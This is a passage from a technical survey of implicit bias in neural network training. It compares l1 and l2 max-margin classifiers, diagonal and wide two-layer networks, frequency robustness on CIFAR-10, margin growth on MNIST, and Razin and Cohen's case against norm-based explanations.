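| ℓ1 (hyperbolic entropy) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| ℓ2 (gradient flow) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| ℓ4 | (1, 1.26) | (1, 2) | (1, 8) |

A depth-2 diagonal network therefore favours the sparse classifier under gradient flow and the ℓ2 max-margin classifier under mirror flow with p = 4. When the classifier is trained directly, gradient flow gives the ℓ2 max-margin classifier and mirror flow with the hyperbolic entropy gives the sparse one. The implicit bias depends on both the optimiser and the parameterisation, so a description of it is incomplete unless it names both.

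The theorem guarantees only a KKT point. Where p/L is below 1, as in three cells of the table, the starting weights can lead to a KKT point other than the one listed. In the ℓ4 row, equal positive layers reach the listed directions. At depth 3, for instance, once the weights are far from the origin, each layer weight grows in proportion to xᵢ, so βᵢ grows in proportion to xᵢ³.

This theorem does not cover sign descent, whose ℓ∞ geometry is a limiting case. If every weight in a diagonal network starts at the same positive constant, each sign step on the point (1, 2) adds the same amount to every weight. The predictor then keeps the direction (1, 1) at every depth, so the extra layers don't change the classifier.

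## Test error and evidence from nonlinear networks

A classifier with the largest margin in some norm can still predict badly on new data. With 20 training examples of 10,000 inputs each, for example, many directions separate the classes. Whether the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 max-margin classifier does better depends on how information about the label is distributed across the inputs.

### One relevant input or many weak ones

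In the first case, every input is a random sign, +1 or −1, and the label equals the first input. The vector (1, 0, …, 0) gives every training point a score of 1 and has ℓ1 norm 1. No vector with a smaller ℓ1 norm can do this, because no input exceeds 1 in absolute value. This vector is the only ℓ1 max-margin classifier unless another input matches the label on all 20 examples or differs from it on all 20, which has a probability of about 2%.

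The signed training points are almost perpendicular, so the ℓ2 max-margin classifier is close to their sum. In this sum, the first weight is 20 and the other 9,999 have random signs and a typical magnitude of about 4.5. On a new input, those 9,999 weights add noise with a standard deviation of about 447 to a signal of 20, so the classifier is right only 52% of the time.

Now suppose every input carries a little information about the label. Each entry of the signed data point yx is 0.2 plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, so a single input predicts the label correctly 58% of the time. With 20 training points, the ℓ1 classifier uses at most 20 inputs, and any weighting of 20 inputs is right at most 81% of the time. The ℓ2 classifier is close to the average of the signed training points and uses all 10,000 inputs. On a new data point, its signal is about 400 and its noise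 about 30.

| Data | ℓ1 accuracy | ℓ2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant input | 100% (in 98% of data sets) | 52% |
| 10,000 weak inputs | At most 81% | Above 99.9% |

Standard margin bounds on test error have the same dependence. Under the ℓ2 bound, the number of examples needed is proportional to (length of the longest input vector / ℓ2 margin)². Under the ℓ1 bound, it is proportional to ln d times (largest input entry / ℓ1 margin)². With one relevant input, the correct classifier guarantees a margin of at least 1 in both norms, so these quantities are at most d and ln d. The value of ln d is 9.2 for 10,000 inputs and 13.8 for a million. With many weak inputs, the length and the ℓ2 margin both grow like √d, so the ℓ2 bound does not get worse as d increases.

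Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that the number of examples needed by logistic regression with an explicit ℓ1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotation-invariant method, one whose predictions stay the same if we rotate all the inputs, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to d.

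This lower bound applies to fully connected networks. According to *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020), a network trained by gradient descent is rotation invariant if its first layer is fully connected and starts at zero or from a rotation-symmetric distribution, and if the updates to later layers depend on the inputs only through the first layer's outputs. Training the linear classifier directly from zero is also rotation invariant. The invariance holds at every step of training, so the bound still applies if training stops early. It also applies if more layers or nonlinear functions follow the first layer.

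A diagonal network is not rotation invariant, but how soon this lowers its test error depends on its initial scale. In the example with one relevant input, suppose every weight in the doubled depth-2 network starts at α, and let s be the accumulated loss per example. While the examples have nearly equal losses, the weight on the relevant input grows like sinh(80s), while the weight on an input that matches the label on 15 of the 20 examples grows only like sinh(40s). By a rough calculation, a network with α = 0.003 is right on about 98% of new inputs by the time the loss on each example has fallen to a third of its initial value. With α = 1, it is still right on only about 52% when the loss becomes too small for double-precision arithmetic.

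The diagonal network's advantage also holds when the labels are noisy. Warmuth (2024) proves in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* that, for regression on a noisy sparse target, rotation-invariant methods do poorly even with more examples than input dimensions, while gradient descent on a depth-2 diagonal network learns the target much more efficiently. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) treats classification, with labels drawn from a logistic model that has s nonzero weights. After training on n examples, the diagonal network's excess risk is of order (s ln d)/n, much smaller than that of rotation-invariant methods.

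The choice of optimiser can cause a similar reversal. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares gradient descent with the ideal version of Muon on linear classifiers with matrix inputs and the exponential loss. Each input combines a shared signal with a "shortcut", a rank-one pattern specific to that example. Shortcuts help a classifier fit wrong training labels but are useless on new inputs.

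In a simulation with 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of a wrong label, both methods fitted all the training labels after one step. When all the shortcuts shared a singular direction, ideal Muon was almost always right on new inputs and gradient descent was close to chance. When the shortcuts had different singular directions, gradient descent did much better. Braun and colleagues also prove that ideal Muon can generalise well after one step and then get substantially worse as it approaches its limiting direction.

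### Robustness to changes in frequency

A margin also limits how much an input can change before the classifier changes its label. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, applied this idea to two-layer linear convolutional networks, which converge to the classifier with the smallest ‖β̂‖₁ under the margin constraints. If δ is a change to the input and δ̂ its Fourier transform, then

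|⟨β, δ⟩| ≤ ‖β̂‖₁ · maxₖ |δ̂[k]|,

and a δ with suitable phases attains equality. A training point with a score of 1 therefore keeps its label as long as every frequency of the perturbation has magnitude below 1/‖β̂‖₁. Minimising ‖β̂‖₁ makes this limit as large as possible.

For the training point (1, 2), the limit is 2.12 for the convolutional network's classifier, 1.77 for direct training and 1.41 for the diagonal network. If we measure the perturbation by its largest entry instead, the limit is the ℓ1 margin, which is largest for the diagonal network.

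This guarantee needs the same convergence assumptions as the convolutional theorem, and it covers only the training points. Faghri and colleagues tested it on synthetic separable data with more input dimensions than examples. The convolutional network slowly approached the maximum robustness, while an explicit penalty on ‖β̂‖₁ reached about the same robustness as a convex solver.

They also attacked nonlinear image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Many of these classifiers had already been trained against other kinds of perturbation. When the attack could change each frequency by up to 20/255, which is still hard to see, accuracy fell almost to zero. The linear theorem treats all frequencies alike, but an ordinary nonlinear classifier was harder to fool at low frequencies. In the examples shown, a low-frequency attack needed a limit of 50/255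 to succeed, while 8/255 was enough for the other attacks.

### Alignment and margin growth in image classifiers

Many practical networks use the ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem that gradient flow converges to a KKT point still holds for homogeneous ReLU networks, but the short arguments about β do not, because a ReLU network can't be reduced to a single weight vector.

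Ji and Telgarsky checked whether layers also become rank one in AlexNet, a convolutional ReLU network, when stochastic gradient descent trains it on CIFAR-10. For each of the last three, fully connected layers, they measured the ratio of the weight matrix's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and at least 1/64 ≈ 0.016 for their 4096 × 4096 layer. The ratios were far above their minimum values, and they describe the result as a reduced form of alignment.

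They call the experiment preliminary, and it is weak evidence. The minimum is a low standard for comparison, since even a random 4096 × 4096 matrix has a ratio of about 0.03. The ratio also does not show whether neighbouring layers align, as they do in linear networks.

The evidence for margin growth is better. Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional ReLU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and continued training long after it had fitted every training image. They removed all bias terms except those in the first layer to make the network homogeneous, and increased the step size as the loss fell. In this experiment, the normalised margin is the lowest score divided by the product of the layers' lengths.

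| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold, as the theory predicts, but test accuracy fell slightly. With a constant step size, the margin reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. Lyu and Li also saw the margin grow in a larger network on CIFAR-10, again with little change in test accuracy. They point out that margin-based bounds usually suggest a lower test error as the margin grows, but do not explain the discrepancy.

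Longer training made the MNIST network more robust. Between epochs 38 and 935, small ℓ2 perturbations became noticeably less able to change the network's predicted labels, on both training and test images. After that, robustness improved little, although the margin more than doubled. A larger normalised margin guarantees more robustness only if the network's sensitivity to its input stays the same, and Lyu and Li suggest that the sensitivity was changing too.

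In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) treats margin growth as a test of whether the max-margin theory applies to modern networks. He also makes the more specific prediction that the final layer should align with the max-margin classifier for the features it receives. Checking this alignment would be a stricter test, because a margin can grow for a long time without getting close to its maximum.

### Wide two-layer networks

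Two-layer ReLU networks show a closely analogous difference between direct and factorised training. If only the output layer trains, the hidden neurons supply fixed features, and gradient descent finds the max-margin classifier for an ℓ2 norm on the output weights. If both layers train, each neuron contributes the product of its output weight and its input weights. As in a depth-2 diagonal network, the smallest sum of squared weights that gives a contribution of size c is 2c, not c². This implies an ℓ1 penalty over all possible neurons, called the variation norm.

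Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove that gradient flow on an infinitely wide network reaches the global maximum of the margin in this norm. They assume that the initial neurons cover every direction, and that the normalised distribution of neurons and the relative weights of the training points converge. The proof also requires a smooth activation, such as the squared ReLU. Their theorem for the ordinary ReLU has an extra assumption that they say is arguably too strong. They give no convergence rate and no estimate of how many neurons are enough.

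They compared training both layers with training only the output layer in networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons. The first two inputs placed each example in one of nine clusters, each with a random label, and all the other inputs were noise. Averaged over 20 runs, training both layers gave a lower test error, both when they fixed the number of inputs at 15 and varied the number of examples, and when they fixed the number of examples at 256 and varied the number of inputs.

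Their bounds on test error suggest why. Let R be the largest input length and Δ the distance between the classes after the best projection onto r dimensions. For the variation-norm classifier, the main term of the bound is proportional to (R/Δ)^p/√n, where p is slightly above (r + 3)/2. With two relevant inputs, r = 2 and p is about 2.5. The corresponding bound for training only the output layer sets r to the total number of inputs, d, so with 15 inputs p is about 9. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that one method is better.

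The lower bound for rotation-invariant methods still applies, because the first layer is fully connected. In this experiment R grows like √d, so even the better bound increases polynomially with the number of irrelevant inputs. Training both layers adapts the network to a few relevant directions but does not give the logarithmic dependence that a diagonal network can achieve.

Chizat and Bach also initialized a ReLU network with very large weights. It first approached the max-margin classifier of its tangent kernel and later the max-margin classifier for the variation norm, the same order as in a diagonal network with a large α.

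### A ReLU network that misses the maximum margin

With few neurons, a ReLU network can fail to reach even a local optimum of the parameter problem. Vardi and colleagues train a network with two hidden neurons on the points (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1. One neuron starts with a positive output weight and a positive weighted sum on both points. The other starts with a negative weighted sum on both, so its output and gradient are zero and its weights never change.

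The active neuron has to classify both points by itself, and its input weights converge to the direction (0, 1). At a score of 1, the sum of squared parameters is 8, while two neurons that each classified one point would need only 3.88. The limit is not locally optimal, because using the inactive neuron even slightly would lower the sum.

If the input weights have uniformly random directions and the output weights have random signs, the probability of such a start is about 0.6%. Vardi and colleagues note that the gap can be arbitrarily large when the two points are nearly opposite, but such starts are then rarer. With the points (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the stuck network has a sum of squares of 200 instead of 4, but this happens in about one run in 100,000.

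More neurons should help, because a wide network almost certainly starts with some neurons that respond only to (1, ¼) and others that respond only to (−1, ¼). On the original points, about 42% of random neurons are of each kind. Chizat and Bach assume that the initial neurons cover every direction, which also ensures that both kinds are present. For finite width, Vardi and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one, if every neuron receives a nonzero sum on every training point in the limit.

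### A case that no norm explains

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, question whether implicit bias amounts to minimising any norm. They consider a linear network whose weight matrices multiply to a 2 × 2 matrix W. Training uses squared loss to fit w₁₂ = 1, w₂₁ = 1 and w₂₂ = 0, leaving w₁₁ free. The nuclear and Frobenius norms are smallest when w₁₁ = 0.

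Under gradient flow with balanced layers, the determinant of W never changes sign. If it starts positive, which has probability ½ under many common random initialisations, then

w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁

throughout training. As the network fits the data, the right side approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so w₁₁ must go to infinity. With the loss defined as half the sum of squared errors, w₁₁ is at least about 70 at a loss of 10⁻⁴ and about 7,000 at 10⁻⁸. Every norm of W therefore grows without bound, even though solutions with small norms exist. Meanwhile, W gets closer and closer to a matrix of rank one, and Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the bias better than any norm.

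The argument holds at every depth of 2 or more, however small the initial weights are, if the loss goes to zero. They prove that the loss goes to zero for depth 2 when W starts as a small positive multiple of the identity, and their experiments support this more widely.

This rules out a norm as a general explanation for linear networks with several outputs trained on squared loss. It does not contradict the margin theorems for single-output classifiers. Razin and Cohen list those classifiers as a separate case, in which earlier work found a norm or margin that training optimises. In the margin theorems, the norm determines only the direction of β. Rank could not determine that direction, because β is a single column and every nonzero column has rank one.
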